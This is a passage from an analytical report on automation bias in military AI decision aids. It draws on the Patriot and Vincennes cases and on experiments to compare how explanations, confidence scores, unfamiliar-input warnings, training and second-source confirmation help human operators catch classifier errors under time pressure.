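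An explanation probably would not have saved the aircraft. A display showing that its speed and heading matched a missile's might have made the classification more convincing to a crew that had little time and believed it was under attack. A working signal that the aircraft was friendly would have been more useful.

The human part of this case applies well to learned systems, because a crew that expects the machine to be right, has seconds to decide and has no independent information will probably accept its mistakes however the software works. The technical part applies less well. Engineers could read the Patriot's rules afterwards and work out which friendly flights would look like missiles, which is harder to do with a learned system. Two accidents also don't show how often crews accept wrong classifications, because that would require a count of the ones they rejected.

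Teaching crews to distrust the machine would risk making them reject correct outputs. Kahn and colleagues write that in the *Vincennes* disaster, the Aegis system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew overrode it. This is hard to reconcile with the diagnosis Wood quotes, which blames overconfidence in the system. If Kahn and colleagues are right, more trust in the output would have saved 290 lives.

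### Other ways to help people catch errors

A confidence score is quicker to read than an explanation. Bansal and colleagues found that adding explanations to a score brought no further benefit, although their design does not separate the value of the score from the value of seeing the AI's answer. In the uncrewed-vehicle experiment, labelling each recommendation "somewhat" or "highly" confident made no overall difference. When the aid was less confident, students rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a similar result for pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias, but they often made a habit of rejecting all low-confidence advice. A score does not protect against errors made with high confidence, such as the harvester, which gets 94%.

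A warning that an input is unfamiliar is meant to catch that kind of error. None of these experiments tested such warnings on people, but false alarms are an obvious danger. The best check in Chen, Xiao and Fang's experiment also rejected most of the aircraft the system knew. If five of 100 aircraft were unfamiliar and had high scores, an analyst would get about 71 warnings, of which about five would be justified, and most people would soon stop reading them.

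People can learn in training where a system fails before they use it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, using an aid whose advice was right about 87% of the time. In an earlier study, students had followed similar advice only 71% of the time. When the experimenters explained beforehand that the aid used the rules for passing other ships, students followed its advice more and kept a safer distance. The aid in the earlier study did not use those rules, so part of the improvement may have come from the new design. Adding confidence ratings in a further experiment did not help.

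Training also has to prepare people for long periods in which the system makes no errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. In the experiments on drone alerts and uncrewed vehicles, the system was wrong in at least a quarter of cases, which keeps people alert. An analyst whose detector errs once in 50 labels may check less carefully. Units could therefore insert known errors into routine work and see who catches them.

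Requiring a second source to confirm alerts reduces the damage from mistaken acceptances, whatever caused them. Suppose the analysts in the first table need an independent sensor to confirm each alert they accept, and it confirms 90% of real tanks and 5% of other objects. With the explanation, wrong strikes fall from 24 to about one, and tanks struck from 152 to about 137. If one wrong strike counts as much as 50 missed tanks, the weighted error total drops from 1,208 to 83. Without the explanation it would be 82, so the extra errors that the explanation led analysts to accept would hardly matter.

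### Under time pressure

Horowitz and Kahn found that people followed advice slightly more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points for AI advice. Those rounds combined less time with more of the aircraft hidden, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 participants in which longer explanations slowed people down. But in the uncrewed-vehicle experiment, a well-designed display made decisions faster.

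No experiment has compared all five aids under the same deadline. The table lists what each aid would require of an analyst who has a minute and of a crew that has a few seconds.

| Aid | With a minute | With a few seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the output | Time to compare it with the image or other records | Time to read it at most, so it may persuade without being checked |
| Calibrated confidence | Helps decide which alerts to examine | Quick to read, but no help with confident errors |
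| Warning of unfamiliar input | Prompts a closer look | Useful only if the crew has agreed beforehand what to do |
| Training in known weaknesses | Directs attention to likely errors | Available at once if the crew has practised |
| Second source | Time to request another sensor or observer | Useful only if already connected |

In Pharmer and colleagues' experiment, students had eight seconds to choose a manoeuvre, and the explanation that seemed to help was the one they received before the task began. An armed force can likewise brief analysts before a mission on what its engineers have learned from heat maps and edited images. If the mission is over farmland, it can tell them that the detector mistakes long pipes for guns, and show them a harvester as an example.
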